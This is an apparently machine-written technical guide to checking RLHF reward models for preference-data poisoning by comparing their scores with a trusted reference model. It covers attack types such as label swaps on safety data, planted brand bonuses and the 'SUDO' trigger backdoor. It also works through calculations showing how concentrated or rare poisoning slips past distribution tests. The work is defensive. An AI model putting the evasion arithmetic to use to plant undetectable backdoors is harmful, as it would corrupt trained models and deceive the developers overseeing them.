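# Checking reward model scores for signs of poisoning before reinforcement learning

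## What a reward model is, how it gets poisoned, and what can be checked before training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise easily but cannot write down as a rule, such as a helpful tone or a sensible refusal. They first train a language model on good examples of following instructions. They then collect comparisons between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores.

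Anyone who controls part of the comparisons can influence the reward model's scores, and through them the finished language model. Poisoning means planting or relabelling training data so that the trained model does what an attacker wants. After the reward model is trained and before reinforcement learning begins, a developer can look for poisoning by scoring the same texts with the new reward model and an older one they trust, then studying where the scores disagree.

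### How preference pairs become a score

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The label may come from a human annotator or another AI model.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how reward models are usually built. Developers take a language model and add a small linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into one number, the score. Some other reward models grade each step of a chain of reasoning, and some are language models that write out a verdict in words. The checks depend on the common design, which gives each response a single score.

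The rule for learning scores goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden positive strength. If two items have strengths a and b, a judge prefers the first with probability a / (a + b). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score turns this into a formula for preference pairs:

P(chosen preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = score of chosen − score of rejected

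The difference m is called the margin. If a reward model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the margin is 1.5, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen response is about 82%. A margin of zero gives 50%, and a margin of 3 gives about 95%. The formula uses only the margin, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. In practice it minimises a loss, averaged over all pairs:

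loss = −log P(chosen preferred)

For the pair above, the loss is about 0.20. If an attacker swaps the two labels, the margin becomes −1.5, the predicted probability of the "chosen" response falls to 18%, and the loss rises to 1.70. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin equals one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.18 for the correct label and 0.82 for the swapped one. Because the model already ranks this pair correctly, the false label produces a gradient about four and a half times as large as the true label would.

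### How the score steers the policy

During reinforcement learning, developers hold the reward model fixed and train the policy, the language model that is to obtain high scores. The policy writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, give the standard objective, which in simplified notation is:

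maximise: average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. The number β sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *RLHFPoison* that without this penalty the policy tends to collapse into nonsensical text.

The objective has an exact solution, which shows how much a small distortion of the scores can matter. The ideal policy takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(score/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark for reward models, set β to 0.05 in its main PPO runs. At that value, adding 0.1 to the score of one response makes it about 7.4 times as likely relative to the alternatives.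 Real training runs stop well short of the ideal solution, and a policy can only learn from responses that it produces. Still, a modest bonus that recurs in every batch steadily pushes the policy toward the responses that receive it.

### Why stop between the two stages

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and examine the result. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this "prohibitively expensive and time-consuming" and scores fixed test sets instead. The paper is about quality rather than security, but the same approach avoids policy training when checking for poisoning. *Range-GRPO* (2026), a paper on policy training, reports that a competing method took 2.6 hours to prepare the reward model and 16.4 hours to train the policy. The RLHF Book puts single experimental runs at 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, although those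 figures come from a related kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify. An audit of 10,000 responses with two reward models takes 20,000 scoring passes, without generating text or updating parameters.

Checking before reinforcement learning also makes a fault easier to trace. Once it has finished, odd behaviour in the policy might come from the instruction examples, the reward model or the optimisation itself. Before it starts, the developer has two fixed models that turn text into numbers, and can test both on any text.

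The check covers only one stage. Sanderson and colleagues consider attacks on the instruction examples and on the preference data separately, and a clean reward model is no evidence that the instruction examples are clean. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on preference pairs, so there is no intermediate score to check.

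### How poison gets in

Preference labels cost money, so developers often reuse public datasets, and outsiders can add pairs to those. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who writes new pairs but can't control how developers use them. Wang and colleagues assume a dishonest annotator who can only swap labels on existing pairs. Vetting every contributor is hard at the usual scale. For example, the 16,038 human-labelled pairs in the test set of Frick and colleagues came from 6,120 people.

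The attacks described below are experiments that researchers ran on their own copies of the data, so they don't show how often anyone does this outside the laboratory. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which poisons preference data for image generators, assumes that an attacker has access to the crowd workforce and acknowledges that this cannot be verified.

The effect of a given number of false labels depends on where an attacker places them. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 preference pairs, honest annotators pick the worse response one time in five, and, for simplicity, the reward model fits a single margin to all pairs of the same kind. The best-fitting margin is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or 1.39. If an attacker swaps 600 labels at random across the dataset, the margin falls only to 1.36, a change that would be hard to notice. If the attacker instead swaps 600 labels at random within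 one topic that has 1,000 pairs, the margin for that topic falls to −0.24, so the reward model prefers the worse response there. Real reward models share what they learn across topics, so the effect is never this clear-cut. Still, an attacker who can change only a few labels has reason to concentrate them on one topic, and a check based only on averages is likely to miss the result.

### Four kinds of poisoning, sorted by their mark on the scores

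*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by which data the attacker alters, what trigger they use, if any, and what behaviour they aim to produce. Someone who has only the scores needs to classify attacks by the trace each would leave in them.

An attack may damage a whole category of prompts, so that margins shrink or change sign there and stay roughly the same elsewhere. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) ranked preference pairs by how strongly each one reinforces safe behaviour, then swapped the labels of the top-ranked pairs.

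Poisoning that promotes a named entity or theme instead adds a bonus to the score of any response that mentions a certain company, person or cause. Baumgärtner and colleagues added preference pairs in which the chosen response mentions a target such as Coca Cola in a positive tone. Few responses in ordinary use mention any one company, so the bonus raises only a few scores.

Other attacks make the reward model prefer a surface feature, such as length. Wang and colleagues selected pairs where the shorter response had won, dropped those whose reversal would most disturb the reward model, and swapped the labels on the remaining pairs with the largest differences in length. Every response has a length, so the poisoning shows across the entire set, with long responses scoring higher and short ones lower than they would under an unpoisoned reward model.

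The last kind is behaviour tied to a trigger, which is a word, phrase or style that switches the planted behaviour on and is absent from ordinary inputs. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes an attack in which a malicious annotator adds the word "SUDO" to the end of harmful prompts and labels the harmful response as preferred. The attacker wants the margin to change sign when the word is present and stay the same when it is missing, so that ordinary text shows no trace of the attack. Fendley and colleagues also count changes of syntax as triggers, and these can be subtler than a strange word.

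An attack can combine these kinds. Wang and colleagues built a second version of their attack in which the preference for long answers applies only to questions that begin with "How".

### What the checker has, and the three checks

The checker starts with a candidate, a reference checkpoint and an audit set. The candidate is the newly trained reward model under suspicion. The reference checkpoint is a saved reward model that the developer believes is free of poisoning. The audit set is a fixed collection of prompts and responses that both models score. The checker doesn't need access to either model's internals and can begin without the training data.

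The audit set should include preference pairs with trustworthy labels so that the checker can compute margins. The checker can start with public benchmarks. Malik and colleagues, for example, supply 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. Each domain can serve as a slice, which is a part of the audit set whose items share a property. The checker can also define slices that span domains, such as by grouping responses by length or prompts by language.

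A developer checking a new reward model does not know whether there was an attacker, or which category, name, feature or trigger an attacker would have picked. Researchers who test their own attacks have this information. Rando and Tramèr, for example, could append their trigger to every test prompt because they had chosen it. Without it, a developer has to search widely, and the checks do this at three levels of detail.

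The broadest check is to plot the distributions of all the candidate's scores and margins against those of the reference checkpoint and look for changes in spread, shape or extremes. A strong preference for a surface feature should show up here, because it affects the scores of nearly all responses.

Next, the checker compares the models on each slice of the data, measuring how often each model ranks the chosen response higher than the rejected one and by what margin. A collapse on safety prompts may be obvious in that slice even if it barely changes the overall average.

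The most fine-grained check doesn't need categories chosen in advance. The checker predicts each of the candidate's scores from the reference checkpoint's score for the same response, then subtracts the prediction from the actual score to get the residual. A large positive residual means the candidate scored the response much higher than predicted. If many of the responses with the largest residuals praise the same company, the checker has a lead, even if nobody had thought to make that company a category.

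All of this depends on what the audit set happens to contain.

| Kind of poisoning | Check that should reveal it | What the audit set must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to a whole category | Comparison by slice | Enough labelled pairs from that category to measure its margins |
| Named entity or theme | Search for large residuals | Several responses that mention the entity or theme |
| Surface feature such as length | Overall distribution, and slices by that feature | Responses that differ in the feature but are of similar quality |
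| Behaviour tied to a trigger | None, unless the trigger is present | The trigger itself |

A disagreement between the two models also does not prove an attack. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists ordinary reasons why preference data is noisy, such as hard judgements, a shortage of experts, and systematic differences between annotators. A new team of annotators who sincerely like thorough answers would tilt the scores towards length much as an attacker would. In their experiments, Sanderson and colleagues could score responses with an unpoisoned reward model built from the same base model as the poisoned one. Developers seldom have such a model. Their reference checkpoint usually learned from older data, perhaps from different annotators following different instructions, so some of its disagreement with the candidate will reflect changes the developer intended.

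## Choosing a trusted reference checkpoint and putting scores on a common scale

Harmless changes in data or training can make two reward models disagree, and a well-chosen reference checkpoint limits this disagreement. Each model's scores are also on their own arbitrary scale, and rescaling removes most of that difference.

### Four possible references

The previous release is the easiest reference to obtain, and the developer already knows how a policy behaves after training on it. However, the difference between its scores and the new model's reflects everything that changed between the two releases, often including the base model (the language model from which the reward model starts). Malik and colleagues found that different base models give reward models different abilities, even when the base models come from the same family. They also found that a policy can turn out much worse if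 its reward model comes from a different lineage, so a developer who moves to a new policy has reason to change the reward model's base too. Also, if both releases were trained on a public dataset that already contained planted pairs, both give the attacker's content the same bonus, so comparing their scores doesn't reveal it.

A developer can instead train a reference on vetted pairs alone, such as those that its own staff labelled or rechecked. The difference between the two models' scores then reflects everything the unvetted data contributed, much of which will be harmless. The vetted set is usually smaller, so the reference may rank responses less accurately, especially on topics or in languages that only outside data covers. Vetting is least effective against poisoned pairs that each look reasonable on their own. A reviewer would catch a pair that favours a harmful answer, but has little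 reason to reject one whose chosen response is well written and praises a soft drink.

For a narrower comparison, a developer can train the reference with the same recipe and base model but leave out one data source, usually the newest or the least trusted. Any score difference larger than the spread between clean retraining runs then points to that source. The difference may still be legitimate. For example, if only that source contains Portuguese, the two models will score Portuguese text differently even without poisoning. The reference will also be poisoned if the attacker contributed to a second source, or if one public dataset copied poisoned pairs from another. Each source tested requires an extra reward model training run, which takes little compute compared with reinforcement learning. But ten sources can be left out in 1,023 combinations, so a developer can test only a few.

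An independent public reward model is already trained and was not trained on the developer's private data, but it differs from the candidate in almost every other respect. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score more than 7,000 things, people and concepts as answers to a question asking which is the greatest ever. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first. The average Kendall's tau between two models was 0.55, so they put about 22% of pairs in opposite orders, ignoring ties.

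A public reference can also have its own faults. In the same experiment, the ten models placed "Black people" at an average rank of 6,591, while visitors to a ranking website had placed it near 203. A candidate without that bias would score such texts far above the reference, so the check would flag the less biased model.

Public models are also less independent than their different names suggest. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes two Skywork models trained on the same 80,000 public preference pairs and a third model, URM, built on one of them. If someone had poisoned those pairs, all three models could be affected, and so could a candidate trained on the same data. When nobody knows the true reward, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) suggests grouping reward models that agree, on the grounds that a larger group is more likely to be right. The idea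 is otherwise sensible, but this overlap weakens it because the models need to have reached their agreement independently.

The previous release is a sensible first reference because it is already available. If its scores differ from the new model's in a suspicious way, retraining the reward model without the suspect data source gives much clearer evidence. A public model is most useful as a second check on a particular piece of content.

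### Why raw scores cannot be compared

The constant that one can add to a reward model's scores without changing its predictions can be different for every prompt. Let s(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x, and let c(x) be any number that depends on the prompt alone. Adding it to both responses in a preference pair gives this margin:

[s(x, chosen) + c(x)] − [s(x, rejected) + c(x)] = s(x, chosen) − s(x, rejected)

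The Bradley–Terry loss therefore stays the same, and training has no reason to settle on one c(x) over another. The constant also drops out of the ideal policy:

probability of y = start(y) × e^((s(x, y) + c(x))/β) / Z(x)

Here start(y) is the starting model's probability for the response, and Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses. The factor e^(c(x)/β) appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum, so it cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states both results as lemmas and treats reward functions that differ only by c(x) as equivalent. The same paper notes that although a prompt-dependent term does not change the optimum, it can give the policy gradient high variance and make learning unstable.

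Raw scores can be misleading. In the constructed example below, the candidate's scores are the reference's scores plus a different constant for each of four prompts.

| Prompt | Reference: chosen, rejected | Constant added | Candidate: chosen, rejected | Margin in both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2, −0.3 | 1 | 2.2, 0.7 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.4, −0.4 | 2 | 2.4, 1.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1, −1.1 | 4 | 4.1, 2.9 | 1.2 |
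| D | 0.6, −0.5 | 5 | 5.6, 4.5 | 1.1 |

The two models express exactly the same preferences and have the same ideal policy, because all four margins are identical. Their scores still look very different. The reference's scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.68, the candidate's average 3 with a standard deviation of 1.52, and the correlation between the two sets is only 0.13.

Now suppose the rejected response to prompt D mentions a company and poisoning adds 2 to its score. The candidate's average rises only from 3.00 to 3.25, which is easy to miss next to the harmless shift of three points. But the margin on D falls from 1.1 to −0.9, so the candidate scores the worse response higher.

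Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give the general theory in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A reward function is partially identifiable when even unlimited data would leave several versions possible. This ambiguity is harmless if every remaining version leads to the same result in the intended use. So c(x) is harmless for reinforcement learning, because the optimal policy is the same whatever its value, but it does change a histogram of raw scores. A check should therefore use quantities that don't depend on c(x).

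Their theorems also show that comparisons between any two courses of action, including ones that begin in different situations, leave only one constant undetermined for the whole reward function. Preference pairs only compare responses to the same prompt, so they leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

### What scale does during training

Multiplying all scores by a positive number preserves every ranking but changes the size of the margins. In theory, noise in the labels determines that size, so a model with margins twice that size would be overconfident. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons with this kind of noise show how far apart two rewards are, while noiseless ones show only their order.

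The theorem assumes unlimited data and labellers who err exactly as the formula predicts. An AI judge that always gives the same verdict on a given pair produces almost noiseless labels. With such labels, the loss keeps falling as margins grow, from 0.049 at a margin of 3 to 0.002 at a margin of 6, so the final scale depends partly on when training stops. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) treats scale as arbitrary in practice and warns against comparing average margins across models.

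The training algorithm determines whether the scale of the scores affects the policy. In PPO with a KL penalty, the optimal policy depends on the score divided by the penalty coefficient β, so doubling all scores has the same effect as halving β. At a β of 0.05, doubling a bonus from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the response's relative likelihood by about 55 instead of 7.4. A change of scale can therefore move the policy much further from its starting point without changing any rankings. Some PPO implementations, including one in the experiments of *Direct Preference Optimization*, remove much of this effect by normalising scores first.

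Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the policy write several responses to each prompt and compares them with one another. Its standard form gives each response an advantage, the number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The subtraction removes c(x), and the division removes the scale. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) found that policies in one set of GRPO runs moved about equally far from the starting model whichever reward they trained on, because the recipe discarded the reward's scale.

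The division can also amplify a very small bonus. Suppose four responses score 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.05, and the last owes its extra 0.05 to poisoning. Its advantage is 1.73, and the others each have an advantage of −0.58. A bonus of 5 would produce the same advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two responses, the advantages show only which one scored higher. A checker who dismisses a bonus because it is tiny on the raw scale could therefore badly misjudge its effect.

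The variant Dr. GRPO subtracts the average but skips the division, so scale matters again. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates the difference for tasks with right or wrong answers. For a policy that succeeds with probability p, standard GRPO weights a small improvement by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight is 2 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 10 when it succeeds one time in a hundred. Dr. GRPO uses a weight of 1 in both cases. Before judging a change of scale, a checker needs to know which of these algorithms will use the candidate.

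### What the scores of public reward models look like

Reward model scores do not normally follow a standard distribution against which any model could be judged. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), introduced the RewardBench benchmark and recorded the scores that public models gave to its prompts and responses. In an appendix, they write that an ordinary reward model's scores should in concept be close to a unit Gaussian, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, because reinforcement learning algorithms work well with such rewards. They found that this is "normally not the case". Models trained with direct preference optimisation, which yield a score only indirectly, gave large negative numbers throughout because their scores add up the logarithms of many probabilities.

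Newer work also finds no common shape for score distributions. Christian and colleagues gave their ten models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary (about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens) as a response. The distributions had a long tail of high scores. In one small model, scores ran from about 4.6 for "LOVE" to below −9.6. *AdaBoN* (2025), which studies how to pick the best of several generated responses, found a long tail of low scores for most prompts when a Qwen model wrote the responses and a reward model from the Armo family scored them. Two other reward models gave much less lopsided distributions for responses from the same Qwen model.

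Score units also differ widely between reward models. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models' internals, shifted the internal state of two models along a direction that represents agreement. A shift of one unit moved a Skywork model's score by about one point and ArmoRM's by roughly a hundredth as much, so a bonus of 0.05 might be large on ArmoRM's scale.

An odd-looking histogram alone therefore doesn't indicate poisoning. The useful comparison is with the reference checkpoint's distribution on the same audit set, once both models' scores are on a common scale.

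### Ways of putting two models on one scale

In the table below, s is a model's score for one response. "Prompt average" and "prompt SD" are the mean and standard deviation of that model's scores for all audit responses to the same prompt, and "overall" refers to the whole audit set.

| Method | Formula | Harmless differences it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | s(chosen) − s(rejected) | A constant for each prompt |
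| Centring within a prompt | s − prompt average | A constant for each prompt |
| Z-score within a prompt | (s − prompt average) / prompt SD | A constant and a scale for each prompt |
| Overall z-score | (s − overall average) / overall SD | One constant and one scale per model |
| Min–max scaling | (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | One constant and one scale per model |
| Fitted linear map | candidate's score ≈ a + b × reference's score | One constant and one scale per model |
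| Kendall's tau | (pairs in same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs | Everything except order |

Margins are the simplest remedy and the easiest to interpret, but they discard whatever the two responses share. If both mention the attacker's company, the bonus a poisoned model gives for the mention cancels out. Margins also require labelled pairs and don't correct for differences in scale.

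Centring needs no labels and works with any number of responses. Hamidieh and colleagues use it to remove prompt-only terms before comparing rewards. When one response receives a bonus, centring also lowers the scores of the other responses to the same prompt. With two responses, a bonus of 1 appears as +0.5 on the response that received it and −0.5 on the other. With eight, it appears as about +0.88 on that response and −0.13 on each of the rest. A checker using centring should therefore collect several responses per prompt and make sure that not all of them contain the suspicious content.

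Z-scores within a prompt also discard how far apart the reward model scored the responses. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate responses, uses them to combine reward models with different scales and offsets. In a poisoning check, they have the same weakness as GRPO's division, because trivial differences can produce extreme values when all responses to a prompt are about equally good. They are still worth computing if GRPO will train the policy, because they resemble the signal the policy will receive.

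Overall z-scores are popular because they make two histograms easy to overlay. In the constructed example, they would give both models a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the correlation would stay at 0.13 because one constant per model cannot undo four different constants. Min–max scaling, which *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) uses to compare models with different output ranges, has the same limit. It also compresses ordinary scores when one score is extreme. If ordinary scores run from −2 to 2 and one planted response scores 10, all the ordinary scores end up in the lowest third of the new scale.

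A fitted linear map estimates how the candidate's scores depend on the reference's, and the residual is the part of the candidate's scores that the map doesn't predict. The checker should centre the scores before fitting the map. In the constructed example, before any poisoning, the best line through the raw scores has a slope of 0.29 and explains about 2% of the variation. After centring, the slope is 1 and the line explains all of the variation. The slope equals the ratio of the candidate's standard deviation to the reference's, multiplied by the correlation. Two models with equally spread scores and a correlation of 0.8 therefore give a slope of 0.8 even though their scales match, so a checker who wants to know whether the scale has changed should compare the standard deviations directly.

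The map can also hide part of an attack. If poisoning raises the scores of many responses that the reference already scored highly, the fit attributes some of the increase to a larger scale. Hamidieh and colleagues assess a related fit on held-out samples. This guards against fitting noise, but not against poison that is also present in the held-out samples.

Rank correlation is unaffected by changes of scale or any other distortion that preserves the order of the scores. The checker should calculate it separately for each prompt, since c(x) can arbitrarily change the relative order of responses to different prompts. Rank correlation also ignores the size of each score change, which makes it poor at detecting narrow poisoning. Suppose an audit set has 1,000 responses to one prompt, and poisoning moves five of them from the middle of the ranking to the top. Kendall's tau only falls from 1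 to about 0.99.

A workable default is to centre both models' scores within each prompt, compare their standard deviations, and then fit a single slope. The checker should also keep the raw scores, because each of these steps discards information.

### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues combine centring and correlation in a single measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance. They designed it for agents that take many steps in an environment, where one can alter rewards along the way without changing which behaviour is best. Its first stage rewrites both reward functions in a standard form that removes such alterations. When the whole task is one prompt and one response, no later rewards remain to consider, and the standard form is the score minus an average score for that prompt. The second stage takes the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted scores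 and converts it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for exact opposition. A correlation of 0.98 gives 0.1. The two models in the constructed example are 0.66 apart on raw scores and 0 apart after centring.

The first stage needs one adjustment for language models. EPIC averages over the same set of actions in every situation, which here would mean scoring a recipe as an answer to a tax question. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises this because learned reward models are inaccurate far from their training data. A checker can instead average over only the responses written for each prompt. This amounts to ordinary centring and departs from EPIC's exact definition.

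EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, which makes the role of the reference explicit:

distance(candidate, true reward) ≤ distance(candidate, reference) + distance(reference, true reward)

The check measures only the first term on the right. If the reference is poisoned in the same way, that term can be close to zero while the second is large.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much a policy can lose by training on one reward function instead of the other. The limit is proportional to a number K, which depends on how well the comparison data cover what the trained policies do. Suppose a policy learns to use a phrase in half of its responses, but only one audit response in 10,000 contains it. K is then at least 5,000, and the guarantee is too loose to be useful. If no audit response contains the phrase, no value of K works and there is no guarantee. *STARC*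 (2023) later proved that no distance of EPIC's type is "sound", meaning that a small distance does not always imply a small loss relative to the range of outcomes that policies can achieve. For poisoning checks, EPIC is best used as a summary of overall agreement on the audit set, alongside methods that examine individual categories and responses.

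## Comparing the overall distribution of scores

Comparing all the candidate's scores with the reference checkpoint's is quick and can reveal poisoning that weakens or distorts the reward model as a whole. It is much less effective when poisoning changes only a few scores in a thousand, because the ordinary scores hide the change.

### How to run the comparison

The checker first chooses which responses the two reward models will score. Stored preference pairs can be reused for every release, and their labels let the checker compute margins. But their responses may come from people or older models, whereas during reinforcement learning the reward model will score the policy's own responses. The checker should therefore also sample several responses to each prompt from the starting policy, and save them so that both reward models score identical text. These responses usually have no labels,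 so the checker uses prompt-centred scores instead of margins.

Careless formatting can create false differences between models' scores. Most reward models produce the score at the last token, so the test text should end the same way as the training text. For this reason, Wu (2026) added an end-of-sequence token to every test response in *Aligning to Illusions*, a study of corrupted preference labels. Similarly, if one model truncates responses at 512 tokens and the other at 4,096, their scores for long responses may differ for reasons unrelated to preferences.

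Once both models have scored everything, the checker records the standard deviation of each model's margins and prompt-centred scores, then puts the two models on a common scale.

The checker can then overlay the two models' histograms, with one plot for margins and another for prompt-centred scores. A quantile–quantile plot is often easier to read. To make one, the checker sorts each model's scores and plots the candidate's lowest against the reference's lowest, and so on up to the highest. A straight line means the two distributions have the same shape. If the line bends upwards at its right-hand end, the candidate's highest scores are more extreme than the reference's.

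### What each statistic measures

The mean margin measures how strongly a model prefers the chosen responses on average, but it can miss changes that cancel out. For example, if a poisoned model gives a bonus to a company's name, and the name appears equally often in chosen and rejected responses, half of the affected margins rise and half fall. The mean score is also useless after prompt-centring, which makes it zero for every prompt.

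The standard deviation can reveal some changes that leave the mean the same. Suppose clean margins have a standard deviation of 1, and poisoning adds 0.5 to a margin when the chosen response is longer and subtracts 0.5 when it is shorter. If the two cases are equally common and unrelated to the clean margin, the mean stays the same and the standard deviation rises to 1.12.

Quantiles describe particular parts of the distribution. The 99th percentile, for example, is the value that 99% of scores do not exceed. Comparing several quantiles shows whether a change lies in the middle of the distribution or in its tails.

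The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest vertical gap between the two models' cumulative curves, which give the share of scores at or below each value. For margins, the height of the curve at zero is the share of pairs that the model fails to rank correctly. The difference in accuracy is therefore the gap between the curves at zero, so the KS distance can never be smaller than that difference.

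The Wasserstein distance is the area between the same two curves. It equals the average distance scores would have to move to turn one histogram into the other. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare survey answers from people and language models, because a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" then counts as smaller than a shift to "strongly disagree". The KS distance is much less sensitive to how far scores move. If poisoning raises some scores by 40 standard deviations instead of 4, the KS distance hardly changes, but the Wasserstein distance becomes ten times as large.

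### The shape depends on who wrote the responses

A histogram of scores depends on the responses being scored as well as on the reward model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. The way a researcher selects responses also affects the distribution. In the maths experiments in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), freshly generated answers scored around 25, while the rejected answers in the test pairs averaged around 15.

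The spread of scores on the starting policy's responses also affects how quickly the policy improves. Razin and colleagues prove that when scores for the same prompt vary little, improvement is slow, however accurate the reward model is. The minimum time for a given improvement scales as the average variance to the power of −1/3, so an eightfold fall in variance doubles that time. If the candidate's scores vary far less than the reference's, and not just because of a change of scale, the developer has a problem even if nobody poisoned the data.

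Scores for a single prompt need not follow a Gaussian curve either. *BEACON* (2025), a paper on when to stop sampling responses, reports that a Gaussian fits the scores reasonably well for most prompts, but that for some prompts a few responses scored far below the rest. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) scored 8,192 responses to each of four prompts with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Skewness, which is 0 for a Gaussian, ranged from −0.75 to −0.22, so all four distributions leaned towards a longer tail of low scores. Christian and colleagues found the opposite skew when they scored single tokens.

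*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reports that scores for individual prompts had two peaks with all three reward models it used. It suggests that the Bradley–Terry loss pushes responses into a preferred group and a non-preferred group. Its histograms are for maths problems, with 1,024 responses to each, so the peaks could also correspond to right and wrong answers.

The two models' histograms may differ on the same text for harmless reasons. Developers often build preference pairs by generating N responses to a prompt, labelling the best one as chosen and picking the rejected response from the others. Pukdee and colleagues analyse a simplified version of this method and show that margins grow roughly in proportion to N, while the ranking of responses stays the same. If one response beats 90% of the alternatives and another beats half of them, doubling N from 4 to 8 adds about 2.4 to the margin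 between them. A developer who raises N between releases may therefore see a much wider histogram without any poisoning.

### The dilution limit

Suppose poisoning changes the margins of a fraction q of the audit pairs. Let F(t) be the share of clean margins at or below t, and let G(t) be the same share among the poisoned margins. The candidate's overall distribution is then a mixture:

H(t) = (1 − q) F(t) + q G(t)

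Subtracting the clean distribution gives the gap between the two curves:

H(t) − F(t) = q (G(t) − F(t))

F and G are shares between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1, and the KS distance is at most q. Even if the attacker made the affected margins a thousand times larger, the distance would not exceed q. The formula assumes that the affected pairs were typical before the poisoning, but the limit holds even if they were not, because the unaffected pairs contribute equally to both curves and the affected pairs are only a fraction q of the total.

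The usual two-sample KS test flags a difference at the 5% level when the distance between the two score distributions exceeds about 1.358 × √(2/n), where n is the number of scores from each model. Poisoning that affects 0.5% of the pairs produces a distance of at most 0.005, however far it shifts their scores, and the threshold falls that low only when n reaches about 148,000. With one margin for each of the 1,865 prompts in the benchmark of Malik and colleagues, the threshold is about 0.044, so poisoning that affects less than 4.4% of the pairs cannot reach it on its own.

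The value of q depends on the audit set as well as on the attack. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested a public reward model with the "SUDO" backdoor described earlier. Inserting the word reversed the model's ranking in 92.5% of 1,580 test cases, but q is zero if the audit set doesn't contain the word.

Some other statistics can change by more than q. In the constructed example below, clean margins follow a standard normal distribution, and poisoning raises a random 0.5% of them by 4.

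| Statistic | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.02 |
| Median | 0 | 0.006 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1.04 |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.09 | 4.84 |
| KS distance from clean | 0 | 0.0048 |
| Wasserstein distance from clean | 0 | 0.02 |

The 99.9th percentile moves by far the most. In a set of 10,000 pairs, about ten clean margins would lie above 3.09, and poisoning adds about 40 more. A checker should therefore look at the extreme quantiles even when the rest of the histogram looks unchanged. But this reveals poisoning only if the poisoned margins fall outside the ordinary range. If poisoning raises margins from −2 to 2, they land among many ordinary ones and the upper tail hardly changes.

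### Pairing the two models' scores

Comparing two histograms ignores which score belongs to which item. Most of the variation in margins comes from the pairs themselves, since some have an obvious winner and others are close calls. If the checker subtracts the reference's margin from the candidate's for each pair, most of that variation disappears. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to test how typos, translations and other changes in the text affect reward models, comparing a model's confidence on each preference pair before and after the change.

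The constructed example shows how much this helps. Poisoning raises 0.5% of the margins by 4 standard deviations, so the mean rises by 0.02. In an unpaired comparison, the variance of the two models' margins together is about 2.08, made up of 1 from each model and 0.08 from the poisoned pairs. The mean shift reaches the 5% threshold when:

n = 1.96² × 2.08 / 0.02² ≈ 20,000

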